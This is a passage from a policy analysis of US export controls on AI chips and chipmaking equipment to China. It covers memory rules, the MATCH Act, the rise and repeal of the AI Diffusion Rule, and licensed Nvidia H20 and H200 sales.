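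Until December 2024, Chinese companies could buy HBM freely, although they could not buy the best processors. Huawei got most of the HBM for its Ascend chips from Samsung. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, estimated that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

The new control uses a measure called memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

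A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for export to China if its memory bandwidth density is above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, a threshold that covers all HBM in production when BIS wrote the rule. An exception allows American and some allied companies to send stacks below 3.3 directly to a packaging site, under conditions meant to keep them out of AI chips. CSIS therefore gives 3.3 as the point at which the real ban begins.

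An early HBM2 stack, of the type introduced in 2016, moves 256 GB per second and covers about 92 square millimetres. Its bandwidth density is therefore 2.8 GB per second per square millimetre, so it can qualify for the exception. An HBM3 stack moves 819 GB per second and covers about 120 square millimetres, for a density of 6.8. Chinese buyers can get HBM3 stacks legally only if BIS grants a licence, and BIS's policy is to presume denial. Samsung and SK Hynix have to comply because they make their memory with American equipment. HBM already attached to a processor is subject to the limits on that processor instead, which is why the H20 stayed on sale.

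Chinese companies began stockpiling HBM by early August 2024, within weeks of a Reuters report that controls were likely. BIS also left CXMT, the Chinese company best placed to make HBM, off the Entity List. CXMT had raised its capacity from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, making it a very large customer for equipment makers. CSIS cited an unconfirmed report that Japan's government had argued strongly against listing CXMT. The lack of EUV machines hinders a memory maker less than it hinders SMIC. Micron, the leading American producer, did not plan to use EUV until 2025 and was still competitive in most of its markets.

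BIS added XMC, reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM, to the Entity List, but also gave it access to a new licence exception. CSIS considered this access an even greater risk than leaving CXMT off the list.

### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

US rules have barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In early November the US government ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips used for AI. CSIS estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies by then.

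In January 2025 BIS (2025) issued a rule on due diligence so that foundries and packaging companies would no longer simply take a customer's word about a chip. If a foundry makes a logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, it must presume that the chip belongs in the upper band of 3A090 and is meant for data centres. It could rebut the presumption in three ways:

- The designer had approved or authorised status under the rule.
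- The foundry packaged the chip itself and confirmed that the number of transistors was below a limit.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirmed the number.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so a chip like it would exceed the limit. But a designer could divide a large processor into smaller dies and have each one made separately.

The November 2026 rule closed the second and third routes to many designers. Morrison Foerster explained that eligibility depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Designers from China, Russia and other countries of concern, and those from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, can now use only the first route, according to a South Korean press report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). According to the report, the rule aims to stop Chinese investors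 from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, splitting a design to stay under the transistor limit and ordering the pieces from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

The burden falls partly on legitimate businesses. Small chip designers without approved status were the main users of the two closed routes. For example, a Singaporean company designing a networking chip with 10 billion transistors now has to obtain that status, or its suppliers have to treat the chip as a controlled AI processor. South Korea is exposed because Samsung runs a foundry there and six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. 이 reported the industry's fears two days before the rule took effect, but how much work these companies will lose is unknown.

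### Servicing and the MATCH Act

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns. Their American competitors Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to do this at advanced factories there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* called the difference "a major gap in export controls".

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the gap between American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing the equipment. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. The bill would also write existing equipment controls into law, so that a president could not trade them away in negotiations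 with China.

The original bill banned exports of DUV immersion machines to all of China, along with etching machines that work at very low temperatures. An amendment removed the blanket ban on the etching machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The bill also singled out five Chinese companies, which Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* lists as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Company-wide controls would make it harder for these companies to buy a machine for an older factory and move it to an advanced one.

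The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, that it included a version of the Act, and that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original. It would still bar the use of US technology in several advanced tools that companies are currently allowed to export to China. Also on 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had said the Act might slip to 2027 because it needed amendment. Its inclusion in the defence bill makes that delay less likely, but as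 of 8 December the Act was not law.

The Dutch government objects mainly to US measures that take effect outside US borders. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and Chinese state media reported his remarks with evident approval in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). ChinaTalk recalled that in 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the work to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. The comparison is imperfect because the US has been negotiating over chipmaking machines for years and the Dutch government already accepts some US authority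 over them.

Whether a servicing ban would stop China's advanced factories is hard to predict. Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk expect the factories' machines to be unusable within a year. But most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories. Replacement parts would be harder to get. A DUV lithography machine needs new lasers from time to time, and these usually come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, though a Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply them instead. Chinese etching and deposition machines are close to the standard that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography machines are not, so a ban would probably do the most damage to lithography.

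IO+ put ASML's service revenue from China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and reported that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales was at risk. It also reported that, under Chinese decrees of 2026, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it abandons a contract to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore have to break either American or Chinese law.

### Did American limits send business to foreign competitors?

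SEMI, the equipment makers' association, has urged Washington to coordinate controls with its allies, because controls on American companies alone give customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Lam initially warned in October 2022 that the new rules would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in a single quarter. Tokyo Electron has tended to stress China's demand for equipment to make older chips, which the controls mostly leave alone. ASML opposes further limits. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that they would push Chinese competitors to build their own machines faster.

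The companies' accounts give the share of revenue that came from China:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (year to October) | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Lam Research (year to June) | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| ASML (calendar year) | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron (year to the following March) | about a quarter | 44% | just over 40% |

In 2025 the share fell to 30 percent at Applied Materials and 34 percent at Lam. At ASML it was nearly a third that year, and IO+ put it at about a fifth in December 2026.

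In 2023 China's share fell at Lam and hardly changed at Applied Materials, while it rose steeply at the two foreign companies. These figures appear to support SEMI, but ASML's rise is poor evidence because no American company makes competing lithography machines. ASML was also filling a backlog of older Chinese orders, and its customers had reason to buy before the Dutch controls began.

Tokyo Electron is a better test, since it competes directly with Lam in etching and with Applied Materials in deposition. Its sales in China nearly doubled in yen between the years ending March 2023 and March 2025, while Lam's grew by about 40 percent in dollars between the years ending June 2023 and June 2025. The weaker yen explains some but not most of the difference. Tokyo Electron also sells machines that Lam does not, so some of its extra growth may be unrelated to the controls.

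In 2025, the House select committee on China examined the five largest equipment makers and found that non-American companies had sold to Chinese customers whom American companies could not supply. The difference is even clearer in servicing, where American companies had to withdraw their engineers from advanced factories while the other companies' engineers stayed.

The American limits moved some business to foreign companies but did not cause the fall in total sales that Lam and Applied Materials had feared. Applied Materials' revenue from China rose from about $7.3 billion in 2022 to $10.1 billion in 2024. The House committee found that the five companies together sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Chinese factories for older chips were expanding quickly, and many buyers wanted machines before the next round of controls.

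The MATCH Act would reduce the advantage of Dutch and Japanese companies, but it would do nothing about Chinese ones. Naura, China's largest equipment maker, roughly doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024. Dassen warned that if allied companies also had to leave the market, more orders would go to Naura and its Chinese competitors. Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the Act, sees more danger in continued sales. IO+ reported his prediction that China would use the machines to develop its own industry and "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market".

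China was already subsidising its equipment makers before 2022, which supports Moolenaar's view that China intends to replace foreign suppliers. But Chinese factories had little reason to buy unproven local machines while they could get better foreign ones. Dassen's warning therefore seems strongest for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are good enough for those factories to buy instead. China has further to go in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip.

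## The AI Diffusion Rule and the industry campaign against it

Until 2025, the United States used its power over foreign-made AI chips mainly to keep them from China and a few dozen other countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world. "Diffusion" means the spread of AI chips and models between countries. Chip and cloud companies campaigned against the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

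### Caps for most of the world

The rule sorted buyers by their location and by where their ultimate parent company was headquartered. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could keep buying almost without limit. Buyers from China and the other D:5 countries still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included India, Singapore and the Gulf states but also Israel, Switzerland and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

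Each country in the middle group had a national cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of licences up to the cap and refuse them above it. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap in H100s was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

The law firm Perkins Coie also put the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 100,000 for a country whose government gave the United States security assurances. For comparison, Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a single data centre in Memphis in 2024.

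The national cap was looser than it looks, because chips could also reach these countries by routes that did not count towards it:

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales under the national cap | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Vetted national operator | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
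| Vetted global operator from an allied country | 7 percent of the company's own AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, 25 percent in all of them | Depends on the company |

American companies with global status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 of them in the middle group and up to 70,000 in Malaysia alone, more than Malaysia's national cap. The rule therefore gave large American cloud companies an advantage over smaller buyers.

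Vetted status required operators to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, with an outside assessor certifying them every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and on some Chinese networking equipment. A national operator could qualify only if its government had reached an arrangement with Washington.

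### A licence for model weights

The rule also created the first US export control on AI model weights. Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

BIS exempted any model whose weights were already public. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best public model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Companies from the allied group could store their own weights in secure data centres in the middle group without a licence. BIS would presume denial of licences for users based outside the allied group. Selling access to a model over the internet remained legal, so a Brazilian company could pay to use one of OpenAI's models but could not obtain the weights.

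A separate foreign direct product rule extended the control to model weights produced abroad on chips subject to US rules. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) described this as having "breathtaking scope", since nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology. The law firm doubted that foreign developers would know about the US claim of jurisdiction or accept it.

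Under the national cap alone, a country could still have reached the 10^26 threshold. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 50,000 of them reach 10^26 operations in about two months. A country that put its whole allocation into one data centre could therefore have trained a model the United States considered too sensitive to export. The caps could still have kept it from training later models, which is closer to what BIS intended.

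### Why BIS limited friendly countries

BIS said the rule went beyond China because Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement, and because a model's weights, once copied, can be sent anywhere instantly. The rule's preamble, in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), repeats the security concerns behind the earlier controls and warns that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. It also argues that vetted operators could safely spread AI's benefits in medicine, education and food supply.

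The caps were meant to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS explained that the allocations for national operators were about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. The middle group could run AI and train fairly large models, but the most powerful ones would be trained in places where the US government trusted the controls.

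BIS also wanted something to bargain with. According to Gibson Dunn, Washington believed that none of the countries in the middle group had yet adopted suitable export controls of their own. A government could double its cap, or make it possible for its companies to become vetted operators, by agreeing to security terms. This gave countries such as Saudi Arabia and Malaysia a reason to guard their data centres and keep Chinese equipment out of them. The plan depended on American chips having no good substitute, and much of the campaign against the rule was about how long that would last.

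### What companies and governments said

John Neuffer, the head of SIA, objected on the day of publication that BIS had rushed the rule "out the door days before a presidential transition" and without meaningful input from industry. SIA warned that the rule would cede strategic markets to competitors. ITI, whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, had written to the commerce secretary a week earlier. It called the limits on sales abroad arbitrary and asked BIS to publish a proposal for comment instead of a finished rule.

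In a company statement, Nvidia vice-president Ned Finkle called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. He argued that it would control technology already common in gaming computers and do nothing for American security. Writing a week before Trump's second term began, he also praised the first Trump administration's approach to AI.

Oracle executive vice-president Ken Glueck was harsher still, predicting that the rule would rank among "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". He objected that BIS was regulating ordinary commercial cloud services, most of which have nothing to do with training advanced models, and warned that customers would turn to Chinese cloud companies.

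In January 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was confident that the company could meet the security standards and still serve its customers. By late February he was asking the Trump administration to remove the caps but keep the security standards. Smith argued that customers in countries such as Poland, India and Israel would not build on American technology if they feared the supply would run out. He compared the danger to Huawei's rise in 5G telecommunications.

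The European Commission objected to the rule's division of the European Union, which put only ten of the 27 members in the allied group although goods move freely between them all. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland also protested its place in the middle group.

AI developers were more favourable to the rule. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed keeping the three groups but letting more countries into the top one. In an April 2025 filing, Anthropic supported the rule and asked BIS to tighten the exception for small orders, because smugglers could divide a large purchase among several companies that each stayed below 1,700 H100s. It also asked for more enforcement funding, and for more chips for middle-group countries that secured their data centres and signed agreements with the US government.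 In response, Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling.

Each company's position matched its commercial interests. Nvidia earns more when more buyers compete for its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI buy computing power and compete with Chinese developers, so limits on foreign buyers do them little harm and may help them. That is a reason to judge the arguments on their merits rather than by who made them.

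### The trade associations' arguments and the replies

SIA often argues, as Robert Atkinson did about the 2023 rule, that foreign revenue pays for American research. Its members spend close to a fifth of their sales on research and development, and most of their customers are abroad, so a control that reduces sales could erode the American lead it is meant to protect.

The reply, as in 2023, is that other customers would have bought the chips. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill in early 2025, and the rule let its biggest customers, the American cloud companies, buy as much as they wanted in the United States. Nvidia also had enough money for research. In the year to January 2025, it spent $12.9 billion on research and development and $33.7 billion on buying back its own shares. SIA's argument is stronger for companies with spare capacity, or for a period of weak demand. The losses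 suppliers have measured come from other controls, since this one never took effect.

The associations also warn that export limits the United States imposes alone help foreign rivals. Commercial satellites, which Congress moved under strict arms-export rules in 1999, are a precedent. American manufacturers lost sales over the following decade, and a European competitor advertised a satellite that contained none of the American parts that needed an export licence.

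Whether the caps would have pushed buyers of AI chips to other suppliers depends on whether anyone else had chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under President Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. A Polish or Indian company that reached its cap in 2025 would have found few Chinese chips to buy. By contrast, Europe's satellite makers were ready to take orders, and so was Huawei when it sold 5G equipment. But the rule was meant to run for years, and BIS set national caps only to 2027 and said it would review later ones annually. This gave foreign governments a good reason to look for another supplier even if they did not yet need one. The associations' warning would probably have grown more convincing the longer the caps lasted.

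A third regular complaint is inadequate consultation, and it was well founded for the Diffusion Rule. BIS accepted comments until 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying, so it could not have considered all the comments before the rule applied. The Federal Register docket records 67 comments.

The rule gave buyers four months' notice, which BIS could have used to consult on a proposal. Officials can reply that advance warning lets buyers stockpile, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024, but this explains little because the notice period also gave buyers advance warning. BIS more likely hurried because a proposal would have left the decision to the next administration. That administration moved at least as fast with its own rule in November 2026, which took effect on the day of publication.

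### Gulf agreements and an export programme

At first it was unclear whether the new administration would keep the rule. Gibson Dunn told its clients in late January 2025 to prepare for it, because the security concerns behind it had not changed with the president. In April, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw it. Reuters reported that month that officials were considering replacing the three groups with agreements between governments. They were also considering tightening the small-order exception by cutting it from 1,700 H100s to 500.

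On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It told enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. On the same day it published guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and on diversion. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, interpreted this as a narrower focus on China.

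President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day. Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, a new Saudi state-backed AI company, with several hundred thousand more to follow over five years. Two days later, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

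Even if all of those chips were H100s, one year's imports would be ten times the three-year national cap. That comparison exaggerates the conflict with the Diffusion Rule, because vetted operators had separate allocations. G42 could have held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 if it had passed the checks and its government had reached an arrangement with Washington. The American companies could have used their global allocations. But each newer chip uses up much more of an allocation, and a campus of the planned size would probably have exceeded these limits too.

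Critics feared that chips or computing power would pass from the Gulf to China. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, dismissed this concern. AI News quoted him as saying that there was "a great deal of misunderstanding about the diversion of GPUs" (AI chips) and that a friend like Saudi Arabia posed no such risk. Sacks also pointed out that server racks are huge and that an inspector can count them. An inspector can confirm this way that the racks are still there, but can't find out who is renting them.

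The agreements did not remove the licence requirement, which had applied to the Gulf states since 2023, and large shipments took time. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded what would have been the cap for a whole country. The US government still traded chips for security promises, as the Biden administration had planned, but it now negotiated the quantity with each buyer instead of publishing a limit.

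The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, an executive order of July 2025, went further in promoting exports. It directed the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, with government help such as loans. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) set a deadline of 28 November 2025 for companies' comments. The department wanted to create a "menu of priority AI export packages" for allies and partners, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime*.

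*Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IAPS, described the programme as in some ways an alternative to the Diffusion Rule, but concerned only with promotion. The order hardly mentions export controls. IAPS thought that a complete package could stop a country from buying American chips and then running Chinese models on them. It was less sure that companies would want to take part, because customers usually build data centres for many purposes and may prefer to choose each component.

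### Formal repeal and what survived

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after BIS stopped enforcing it. BIS sent a draft rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, apparently to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO, the audit office of Congress, whether BIS could set the Diffusion Rule aside by press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule under the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The decision did not restore the caps.

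BIS repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists the repealed provisions as the worldwide licence requirement, the national caps, the small-order exception, the scheme for vetted data centres and the control on model weights. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, called the repeal one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That description fits the text of the rule, but the repeal had much less practical effect than it suggests because BIS had never enforced any of these limits. The BIS document also added restrictions that companies did have to obey, including a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion.

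Morrison Foerster identified one surviving provision besides the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. This exception lets exporters send chips without a licence to private companies that develop, manufacture or store them, provided the final customers are not from D:5 countries or Macau. It presumably helps companies that assemble servers in Malaysia or Thailand.

One of the Diffusion Rule's aims also survived. The rule would have barred vetted operators from renting out chips to train the most advanced models for companies outside the allied group. The November 2026 rule directly restricts large rentals to Chinese companies, without capping how many chips a friendly country may own.

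### Lobbying, diplomacy or a new president?

If the presidency had not changed hands, the rule would probably have taken effect in some form, since the Biden administration was unlikely to abandon its own rule after four months. But the change of president does not explain why this rule was dropped while others were kept. The Trump administration kept Biden's controls on chips and chipmaking machines for China, and in April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, which the Biden administration had allowed to be sold there.

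The H20 restrictions are also evidence that lobbying does not fully explain the decision to drop the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia opposed both measures, yet the administration imposed the H20 restrictions within weeks of dropping the rule. Industry did shape how the administration justified its decision. BIS's complaints about burdens and innovation closely resembled those of Nvidia and the trade associations, and the senators' letter shows that the campaign had support in the president's party. The similarity does not prove that companies changed anyone's mind, because Trump's officials already favoured deregulation and exports. The administration also went further than some companies had asked, since BIS stopped enforcing the security standards that Microsoft had wanted to keep, along with the caps.

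Diplomacy best explains the timing. European objections in January produced no visible change, and the announcement came on the first day of the president's visit to the Gulf, whose governments were offering large investments and wanted more chips than the caps allowed. The 15 May compliance deadline would have forced some decision that week anyway, but BIS could have postponed the deadline while it revised the rule. The administration wanted to settle quantities country by country, and dropping the caps altogether suited that aim.

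The companies' success in 2025 did not give them lasting control over policy. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the November 2026 rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive. The rule exempts American-owned buyers in the five countries, which protects Microsoft and Oracle, but it gives Nvidia no comparable relief for its other customers there.

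## Licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025. Over the following year the Trump administration agreed to license first the H20 and then the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for payments to the US government. Chinese companies received few of either chip under these licences, mainly because China's government limited what they could buy. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

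### What the April 2025 letter cost Nvidia

BIS told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and a few days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing, officials were concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April and had to cancel another $2.5 billion of shipments, The Decoder reported. In its results for that quarter, Nvidia estimated that it would lose $8.0 billion of H20 sales in the next one. It also wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia revenue soars, but Huang laments China export controls* reported that the write-off was $1 billion less than Nvidia had expected a month earlier because the company could reuse some of the materials.

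The write-down was large because Nvidia had designed the H20 only for China, and customers elsewhere could buy an H100 instead. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia was able to sell its restricted chips to other countries, but it could not do the same with most of its H20s. Its total revenue in the quarter was still 69 percent higher than a year earlier.

### A 15 percent share for the US government

In July 2025 Nvidia said US officials had promised to grant H20 licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Trump said he had first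 asked for 20 percent. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip.

The arrangement had a doubtful legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors in late August that officials expected to receive the 15 percent but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but both had agreed to pay.

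Critics in both parties objected that a payment does not make a dangerous chip safer. Trump answered that the H20 was "obsolete". That was a fair description of its processor but not of its memory, which suited reasoning models.

### Beijing discourages purchases

Fortune (2025) reported that in late August 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the company might sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased. In November she told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Nvidia earned about $60 million under the August licences, so the government's 15 percent share would have been about $9 million.

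China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied there were any. The suspicion had some basis in American politics, since members of Congress had proposed a law requiring exported AI chips to report their location. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had also angered Chinese leaders. In September the newspaper reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

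Beijing seems to have been more concerned about reserving customers for Chinese chipmakers than about backdoors. In 2026 it let some companies import the H200 to train models, although that chip would carry much the same backdoor risk as the H20, since both come from the same American company. The H20 competed more directly with Chinese chipmakers' products.

### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, several weeks after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses, reported that the government would charge a 25 percent fee and that AMD's MI325X would also qualify. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and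 Macau*.

The rule that carried out the decision took effect on 15 January 2026. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s, only just falls within the rule's limits of 21,000 and 6,500, so BIS probably set them with that chip in mind. To get a case-by-case review, an applicant must do more than show that the chip was not made only for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires it to certify that:

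- the sale will not delay any American customer's order for an advanced chip
- production for China will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users
- no military or weapons user will receive the chips or use them over a network
- the buyer has adequate physical security and checks the identity of its own customers

On a strict reading, the condition on foundry capacity would let Nvidia export H200s it already had in stock but would almost rule out having more made for China. TSMC makes the H200 with much the same process as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and it has not had enough advanced packaging capacity to meet demand.

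The rule limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of those to American customers, counted from when the chip first went on sale to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since 2024, for example, it could have sent up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The rule's preamble counts chips, while the regulation itself counts their combined TPP, but the two methods give the same answer for a single model. The limit kept China's supply of any one chip below America's, but made the allowance largest for chips that had already sold well.

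Another condition bars a buyer that rents out computing power from transferring model weights trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and has published many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS did not discuss that case in the rule.

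The laboratory tests must take place in the United States, and the easier review applies only to exports from there. A direct shipment from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so an H200 made by TSMC has to pass through the United States on its way to China. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and similar chips, with exemptions for those going to American data centres. The government thus collects its share as an import tax, which the Constitution allows, and avoids the constitutional problem with the 15 percent arrangement. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* described profit from sales to China as an aim of the January measures, along with priority for American data centres and more chip manufacturing in the United States.

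BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. As a result, ByteDance had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Malaysia, where American officials could presumably inspect them more easily.

### How the H200 compares with other chips

The table uses the manufacturers' published specifications to compare Nvidia's H200 with its H20 and Rubin chips and with two of Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's Rubin generation began shipping in 2026. Huawei announced the Ascend 950DT in September 2025 for release in late 2026.

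| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 141 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3,200 | 128 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4,000 | 144 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 22,000 | 288 |

Like the H100, the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing speed, which matters most for training. Its memory is also faster than the H20's, which gives it a small lead when a model serves one user at a time. Running the 70-gigabyte model used earlier to compare the H20 and H100, the H200 could produce at most 69 tokens per second and the H20 at most 57.

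The H200 therefore improved China's options most for training. It has about a third more TPP than the Ascend 910C and 50 percent faster memory, and it runs CUDA. Supporters of the sales could reasonably say that the United States was keeping its best chips, since Rubin has nearly nine times the H200's TPP. But Chinese companies cannot legally buy Rubin, so they would compare the H200 with an Ascend.

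### What reached China

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each. David Sacks of the White House was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because companies placed the orders but the government decided whether to allow the imports.

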